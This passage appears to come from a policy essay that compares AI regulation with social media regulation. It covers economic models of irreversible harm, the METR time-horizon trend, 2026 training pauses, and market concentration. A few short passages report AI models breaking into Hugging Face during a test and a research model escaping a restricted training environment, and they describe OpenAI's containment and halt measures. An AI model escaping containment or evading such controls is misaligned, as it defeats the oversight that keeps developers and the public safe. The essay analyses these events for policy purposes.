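In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) use a mathematical model to work out how much reversibility matters. Each sector of the model's economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that is better and improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. They call the moment when the harm strikes a "disaster", which can include disinformation and mass unemployment as well as catastrophic harm. After a disaster, every sector that can return to the old technology does so, but some cannot.

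The values below are illustrative. The model measures output and harm relative to the quality of the new technology.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Yearly output of a use that adopts the new technology | 1 |
| e^(−q) | Quality of the old technology as a share of the new, where q is the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0.833 (the new one is 20 percent better) |
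| ρ | Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 0.05 |
| gO | Yearly growth in the quality of the old technology | 0.02 |
| gN | Yearly growth in the quality of the new technology | 0.03 |
| μ | Current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 0.1 (an average wait of ten years) |
| η | Chance that a use cannot switch back after a disaster | 0.1 or 0.9 |
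| δ | Yearly harm from a use after a disaster | Differs between uses |
| L | Highest δ at which a use should adopt now | To be found |

While no disaster happens, the estimated risk falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If a disaster were coming, it could arrive in any year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. With these values, the estimate falls by 1.6 percentage points a year at first, and drops from 20 percent to 8.4 percent after ten years without a disaster.

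A use should adopt the new technology if the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back:

α − e^(−q) > μλη × [e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the extra output from the better technology. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster occurs and the use cannot switch back to the old technology. The bracket is the resulting loss: the old technology's forgone output plus the harm beyond what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − gO or ρ − gN turns a growing yearly amount into its total value today.

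At the threshold L, gain and expected loss are equal. Putting L in place of δ and rearranging gives:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

If only one use in ten would be unable to switch back, η is 0.1:

(L − 1)/0.02 = 0.167/0.002 − 0.833/0.03 ≈ 55.7, so L ≈ 2.1

If nine in ten would be unable to, η is 0.9:

(L − 1)/0.02 = 0.167/0.018 − 0.833/0.03 ≈ −18.5, so L ≈ 0.6

Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where harm after a disaster is at least as large as output, so δ is never below α. In their numerical example, δ is spread evenly from 1 to 5. When η is 0.1, about 28 percent of uses should go ahead. When η is 0.9, L is below α and none should go ahead yet. The two cases differ only in the ability to switch back.

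The wait need not be permanent. With η at 0.9, after ten quiet years the estimated risk would be 8.4 percent and the new technology would be about 33 percent better than the old. L would then be about 1.15, and the least harmful uses could begin.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In this model, a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption. If gN rises from 0.03 to 0.04 while η is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, L falls from 2.1 to about 1.6, and the share of uses that should go ahead halves to 14 percent.

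This happens partly because harm in the model grows with the technology's abilities, so a use that cannot switch back to the old technology does more damage every year. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because starting a few years late gives up only a small part of the total output expected over many decades. Faster growth makes the new technology pull ahead of the old one sooner, which favors adoption for a while, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that the case for caution eventually outweighs this.

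In the economists' example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. These figures are not forecasts. The economists took a 10 percent estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to account for lesser disasters, and they stress that such values are hugely uncertain. The result also depends on harm growing in step with the technology's abilities. They concede that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

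In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too early because they count only the part of the harm that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen, while letting other sectors use it.

### When use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger simply by waiting, however few people use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it suits products whose effects depend on human behavior. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use the product. If a share x of potential users adopt it and nobody sees any harm, the estimated risk changes to:

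new μ = μ(1 − x)/[μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If nobody adopts the product, a 20 percent estimate that it is harmful stays at 20 percent. If half of potential users adopt it and no harm appears, the estimate falls to 11 percent. If all of them adopt it and no harm appears, the estimate falls to zero, because Gans assumes that full adoption would certainly expose any harm.

Regulators then learn nothing by waiting, which can justify releasing even a product with an expected loss in its first year. Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 each year and has a 30 percent chance of also doing harm of 4 each year. Its expected first-year result is 1 − 1.2, a loss of 0.2. A full release would reveal whether the product is harmful, and the regulator would withdraw it if so. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and will bring another benefit of 1 the next year. That chance is worth 0.63 today if people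 value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so the release is worth 0.43 overall.

If the same release could not be withdrawn, it would lose 0.2 in the first year and 0.18 in the second. Gans accepts that irreversibility restores a reason for caution, though a small first release can still be worthwhile if the odds are only slightly unfavorable. He also argues for spending on remedies in advance and for funding several kinds of AI design, so that regulators have something to switch to. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

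Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between waiting and full release. They propose two stages:

1. The regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it limits the product to a test with a certain number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

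They prefer this to making developers pay for harm afterwards, because developers may honestly believe that their products are safer than society thinks. Imagine a product that would earn $500 million and might cause $10 billion of harm. Its developer puts the chance of harm at 1 percent and the regulator at 10 percent. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay $100 million and so releases the product, although the regulator expects $1 billion of harm.

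A tax in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, could stop that release. But an optimistic developer would still test the product on too many people, because it overrates the chance that a test will clear the product. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their taxes by pretending to be pessimists. A limit on the number of users works without that knowledge. It also works if the developer could not pay for a disaster, the problem that Shavell described.

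When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did roughly that with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic chose the restriction itself, while the economists' proposal would leave that decision to a regulator.

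### Which assumptions fit feeds and catastrophic risks

Gans's assumption fits social media feeds well. Gans points out that a new ranking algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Companies can reverse a change to a feed quickly. By this reasoning, it would have been a mistake in 2004 to ban Facebook by law until someone proved it safe.

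But Gans's argument also assumes that full adoption reveals the harm by the next period, and feeds did not meet that condition. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges appeared some seventeen years after the event. Society learns from use only if somebody measures the effects and has the power to act on the results. While nobody measured the effects of the feed, it became harder to change for commercial and political reasons, though the software itself remained easy to change. The lesson for companion chatbots is to allow their release but measure their effects from the first day.

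Learning from use is a poor way to manage catastrophic harm, because the use that reveals the danger may also cause the catastrophe. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is close to the case where η is 0.9, and η might be 1. Testing before release makes more sense here than it did for feeds, and is more practical. Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing has no value if the first release is irreversible. A developer can avoid that problem by testing a model on its own computers before publishing the weights.

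In the escapes of 2026, the AI models that broke into Hugging Face had no customers and did their damage during a test. This is a problem for all three approaches, which are based on the assumption that harm grows with the number of users. A rule that requires testing must also require that the tests run in a secure environment.

Treating each year without harm as evidence of safety also needs care, because the danger may change from year to year. Each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so ten safe years with weak models would be little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one.

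### How much evidence a government needs

Legislators seldom use such models and more often argue about whether there is enough evidence to act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI in September 2024, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science." That principle is hard to dispute, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence.

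One of their reasons is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing dangers down, since lawyers can use internal documents against them in court, which is how Meta's Project Mercury became public. Unless the law requires every developer to investigate and record risks, those that do so voluntarily may put themselves at a disadvantage.

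The evidence also overrepresents harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the shuttle broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation. They print remarks from all three debates and invite readers to guess which debate each came from. The similarity is striking, but it does little to show that the calls about AI are a delaying tactic, because people with honest doubts use the same words.

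Most usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label produces information.

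Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents and document how they could shut a system down. Some object that this is too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only if it persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence.

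This argument is convincing for registration and incident reports, which cost little. Outside risk assessments cost more, and a promise by a company as rich as OpenAI does not show that a smaller one could afford them. Thresholds based on computing power or cost can spare small developers. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are a poor measure of danger, but think a badly drawn one would at worst cause unnecessary paperwork.

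They also criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others, which held that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence, for setting vague goals. Four months later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report on frontier AI, which took a position close to his critics'. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence, and argued that governments need not consider only harm that has already happened. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies also count as evidence.

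The nuclear example is stronger than anything available for AI because physicists could calculate the force of an explosion from a well-tested theory, and no comparable theory predicts what the next AI model will do. ExxonMobil's early climate projections, which the California report puts at 63 to 83 percent accurate, also rested on established physics. In the report's three main case studies (internet security, tobacco and climate change), the danger turned out to be real, but a fair test of early warnings would also include false alarms.

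The report does guard against alarmism in another way, by advising policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. If a model gives an attacker only what an ordinary search would find, restricting the model achieves little. Testers can measure marginal risk before release by comparing what novices achieve with and without the model.

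### ITIF's case against early rules

In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) disputes the assumption that early regulation would have made the online world better.

People disagree about what a better world would look like, including whether platforms should remove more controversial material or less. Ending targeted advertising would protect privacy but might force users to pay. Banning children from platforms would shield them from harm but also cut them off from communities and learning. Even agreement on a goal may not be enough. Congress has failed for years to pass a privacy law because of disputes over who may sue, whether federal law should override state laws, and whether companies must ask users before collecting their data.

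This objection is strong against early rules about speech but weaker against rules on catastrophic harm, because hardly anyone wants AI to help kill thousands of people. Doing nothing also favors one side, here the companies that collect the data, and ITIF itself says Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago. Disputes about method do carry over to frontier AI. People who fear cyberattacks still disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more.

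ITIF also complains that regulation often backfires. A law against online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers, and efforts to save local journalism can leave readers with less high-quality news. Making platforms liable for more of what users post would probably lead them to censor more, while age checks threaten privacy and free speech. These harms are real, but ITIF lists only rules that went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite building codes, seat belts and pesticide regulation as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. ITIF's warning applies most to substantive rules that are hard to repeal, as some early internet laws have been. A duty to report incidents can backfire too, but a legislature can easily correct it.

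ITIF then argues that predicting a world with AI twenty years from now is as impossible as predicting today's social media was twenty years ago. It says that companies made mistakes with social media and learned from many of them, and that it is easy to say afterwards what they should have done. Collingridge would have agreed about prediction, but concluded that people should keep the ability to change course. A regulator who decides whether one model is ready for wider release does not need a twenty-year forecast. Uncertainty also doesn't always favor waiting to regulate. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, uncertainty about an irreversible harm justifies slower adoption. ITIF's argument does hold against laws that fix technical details, since a law written for the Facebook of 2004 would not have covered the feed.

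Finally, ITIF warns that premature rules could cause the United States massive losses and help China, and that they would delay better healthcare, more personal education and tools for disabled people. It doesn't estimate these losses, but there is some evidence that fear of legal costs can deter invention. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

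Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that short delays do little harm does not fully answer this. Their model adds up benefits for a single representative household, but a patient who dies during a five-year delay gains nothing from the faster growth that follows. That is a good reason not to require approval for easily reversed uses such as tutoring or medical paperwork. It is a weaker reason to rush the public release of model weights, because a few months of testing would delay their benefits by only a few months, and nobody could take the weights back if the release proved to be a mistake.

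## Speed of change in platforms and in AI models

A government that decides to act early may still be late if the technology changes while legislators debate. People who say AI moves faster than social media may mean that users adopt it faster, that companies change the product more often, or that its abilities grow faster. With social media, it was mainly adoption that was fast, and laws written with social media in mind can fail when an AI system's abilities grow quickly.

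### Adoption, product changes and growing abilities

Facebook launched in February 2004 and had a billion monthly users by October 2012. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users less than three years later. Organizations have been slower to rebuild their work around AI, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about it. But a diffuse harm from chatbots could still reach many people before anyone had measured it.

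Large changes to Facebook's product were often years apart. The company added the News Feed in 2006 and the "like" button in 2009, when it also began to rank the feed by popularity by default. Instagram added short videos in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Engineers constantly adjusted the ranking software between these changes, but anyone who opened the app could see the large ones.

AI models gain new abilities in a way that social media platforms mostly did not. The platforms' ranking software got better at predicting what would hold a user's attention, which may have mattered a good deal to teenagers, but it was still doing the same job. A new language model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software, even though the chat window looks the same.

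### How METR measures growth

The best-known measure of this growth is the "time horizon" that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculates for each model. It is the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
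2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where it crosses 50 percent.

In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80 percent reliability is only half an hour.

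AI capabilities have recently grown faster than people who follow them closely forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

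In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every 196.5 days overall and every 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

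AI contributes to its own development, whereas a popular feed brought Facebook data and money but did not help design the next feed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that models could barely program four years earlier but now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Code is only part of research, so progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's attempt to estimate the effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

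### Growth during one legislative process

The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and the law applied in full from February 2024, about 38 months later. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every d months, it grows over that period by a factor of:

2^(38/d)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 38 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate, in 2025) | 5.4 | 43-fold |
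| 4 months | 9.5 | 720-fold |
| 3.6 months (late 2026) | 10.6 | 1,500-fold |

Small errors in the doubling time change the growth estimate substantially. If the true figure were 10 percent longer than 3.6 months, growth would be about 770-fold, and if it were 10 percent shorter, about 3,400-fold. Even if a legislature finished the whole process in a year, growth over that year would be roughly tenfold.

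The 1,500-fold figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last. Applied to a 40-hour week, it gives 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work, and nobody has tests that long. Still, legislators should not assume that the models in use when a law takes effect will resemble those they debated. The DSA's drafters could fairly safely assume this about feeds. Instagram's feed in February 2024 was recognizably the same kind of product as in December 2020, and the law still fitted it.

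### What the time horizon leaves out

A model that can finish tasks 43 times longer is not 43 times more dangerous, and the same multiple can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

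The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long human experts need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test suite contained few tasks that long.

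More seriously, the tests may not represent ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, while much real work has neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the 3.6-month doubling time may not apply to everyday work.

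Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in new tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

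Some dangers, though, depend on tasks that are easy to check. An attacker's program either gets into a computer or fails, and the model can try again until it succeeds. A regulator concerned with cyberattacks should therefore pay more attention to METR's faster trend than a regulator concerned with how soon AI will replace managers.

### How feature rules and capability rules go out of date

A rule about a product feature, such as the ban on "like" counts in Meta's settlement, works only as long as the feature matters. Meta could comply but defeat the rule's purpose by showing teenagers another measure of their popularity, such as view counts. Parents and regulators could easily see this failure by looking at the app. The DSA avoids part of the problem by requiring platforms to assess their risks, whatever features they use.

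A rule based on a growing capability can stop serving its purpose even though its wording still applies. Suppose that in early 2026 a legislature had required special security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, expecting only an exceptional model to qualify. By November, models that could finish a week's work would have exceeded the threshold, so it would no longer have identified only exceptional models. In between, nobody could have applied the rule reliably, because METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

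Precautions can become inadequate in the same way, since a test environment that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. Users would not notice that the precautions had become inadequate, so regulators have to check for this.

### Ways to keep rules current

Legislators can give a regulator **updating powers**, which let it change a threshold or a required test without a new law. This works only if the regulator has enough expert staff and uses the power promptly. Under the DSA, researchers had to wait three years to request internal data because the Commission first had to write the detailed rules. Updating powers let officials make important decisions that voters might expect their elected representatives to make, so the law should limit what officials can change.

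Review dates force legislators to revisit a law. The DSA requires a full review by November 2027 and every five years after that, which is reasonable for products that change in steps. But an ability that doubles every 3.6 months would double more than 16 times in five years. A law could instead require a review whenever a measured ability has grown by a set amount, though someone would have to keep the measurements reliable.

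Under **duties triggered by tested abilities**, a developer must take precautions once tests show that its model can do something dangerous, however soon that happens. Nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive, but the rule depends heavily on the tests. METR (2026) tested how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks over ten business days. That is quick enough to fit between model releases, but METR described the work as preliminary.

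*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes a stricter version, in which a company must halt development if auditors do not accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so commercial pressure could lead auditors to approve weak arguments. These are good reasons not to rely on such tests alone, but not to skip them, since a test that misses some dangerous models can still catch others.

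**Checks before internal use** cover the period when a company's staff and research agents already work with an unreleased model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and again before using it internally. Amodei also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. The wait is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which models build better models without human involvement or understanding.

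It is uncertain how much time a waiting period would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reach broadly similar results, but both analyses use the project's model of AI progress, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. A waiting period would still give evaluators time to find problems before a faulty model influenced the design of the next one.

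### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They said companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed it once.

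On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons for concern the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

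The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI later published for research, internal use and release. Training now runs without an internet connection. Monitoring software automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

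On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay did not follow an incident. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing drastically faster than before the summer and that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects. In the announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely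 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that much of the progress continues because Anthropic is not stopping its other research. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Their estimate also does not measure Anthropic's main goal for the delay. If the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost as soon.

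Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this wholly inadequate and compared the company to a driver who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was more welcoming, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice, but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow down. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, given AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

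In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned in September whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic chose the length of its delay and can shorten the next one if a rival pulls ahead. Amodei's proposed legislation would address part of this problem by letting the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects officials' decisions to be disputed because the science of assessing such risks is still immature.

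## Network effects, training costs and the number of companies

A company that slows down for safety may lose customers to its rivals, so the number of rivals affects safety as well as prices. A few companies dominate social media because people join the platforms their friends use, while a few lead frontier AI because training the models takes a great deal of money.

### Why users stay where their friends are

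Social media has strong network effects, which means that the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In a simple model, a platform's value to one user is:

value = a + b × n

Here a is the quality of the product itself, n is the number of the user's contacts on the platform, and b is the value of each contact. If b is 0.1 and a user has 90 contacts on an established platform and 10 others on a new one, the contacts add 9 units of value on the established platform but only 1 on the new one. The user would choose the new platform only if its quality were more than 8 units higher.

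If quality is 5 on the old platform and 12 on the new one, the user gets 14 units from the old platform and 13 from the new one, so the user stays. If all 100 contacts moved together, the user would get 22 units from the new platform. Everyone might be better off there, but nobody wants to move first.

Switching also takes effort, such as finding friends again and saving old photographs. If the user counts that effort as a loss of 2 units, the new platform's quality has to be more than 10 units higher.

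However, people can use more than one platform. Someone who keeps Facebook can install TikTok without losing touch with friends, so TikTok only has to be worth the time it takes. Facebook keeps the user but loses some of the attention it sells to advertisers.

### The November 2025 ruling for Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US antitrust law, sued Meta in December 2020. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and that its only rivals there were Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. The FTC said Meta had protected this monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had allowed both purchases at the time.

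On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. He found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube because Meta's apps have changed. Only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7 percent on Instagram, now goes to friends' content. Much of the rest goes to short videos by strangers, which software selects. These videos are just as entertaining if none of the viewer's friends use the app, so b in the model has shrunk. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025.

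Boasberg relied heavily on evidence about where people go when one app becomes costly or unavailable:

- **Payments:** Meta's expert witness, John List, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who cut back on Facebook gave TikTok 2.7 times its usual share of their time, YouTube 2.1 times and Snapchat 1.9 times.
- **India's ban on TikTok in 2020:** Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook and 150 percent more on Instagram. In a comparison group built from other countries, time on Facebook had not changed and time on Instagram had risen by about 25 percent.
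- **TikTok's half-day shutdown in the United States in January 2025:** Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 percent more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure.

With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent on these apps. Without YouTube, its share was 54 percent, which Boasberg still thought too small for a monopoly. The US Supreme Court has never found a monopoly where a company's share was below 75 percent.

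This evidence has weaknesses. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objected that the ruling gave decisive weight to Meta's experiments on users' time. Someone who cannot reach friends during an outage may watch videos without considering them a replacement. Boasberg acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of how users would respond to a small but significant price increase, the usual test of whether products belong in one market. A monopolist may also have raised its price so far that customers already accept poor substitutes. Lawyers call ignoring this possibility the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about packaging. The FTC raised this problem but did not persuade Boasberg.

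The FTC is appealing, with support from 28 states and the District of Columbia (Texas Attorney General, *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado* and other states) and from economists (*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*). Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026), and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports Meta. The FTC was still pressing its case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

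The ruling partly supports the argument that governments acted too late. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, the FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of its position when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg accepted that personal social networking may once have been a separate market. The industry was very different in 2014, so the FTC might have won a case then.

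TikTok's success counts against the claim that the platforms were too entrenched to challenge, but the added competition did not make social media safer. For people who worry about how long teenagers spend on their phones, it made the problem worse. In an experiment on Instagram, users with Reels, the short videos Meta added to compete with TikTok, spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than users without them.

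### Why training costs favor large AI companies

A new chatbot user needs no friends on the service. The pressure toward a small number of companies comes mainly from the cost of training, which a developer must pay before it has a single customer:

cost per user = F/q + c

A company's cost per user is the cost of training the model divided by the number of users, plus the cost of serving each user. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per user if 100 million people use the model, but $100 per user if only 10 million do. If serving each user costs another $20 and companies charge $40, a company with 100 million users makes $10 per user and one with 10 million loses $80 per user.

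A company breaks even when it has F/(p − c) users, where F is the cost of training its model, p is the price each user pays and c is the cost of serving each user. If p − c is $20, a $1 billion model needs 50 million users, so a market of a billion people has room for 20 companies. A $5 billion model needs 250 million users, which leaves room for four. Rising training costs can therefore drive companies out of the market even if customers can switch freely. These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, because real developers also sell to businesses and can run at a loss while investors are willing to fund them.

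Size helps less once a company is large. Growing from 100 million users to a billion would save $9 per user in this example, so the second- or third-largest company can survive. But with a strong network effect, each user who leaves a smaller platform makes it less useful to those who remain.

Developers seldom publish what they spend on a training run, but *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The data centers cost far more. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but Amazon's figure alone is almost three times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. A newcomer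 with enough money would still have to obtain scarce chips.

The number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba also train large general-purpose models, so at least nine developers are at or near the frontier.

### How followers catch up

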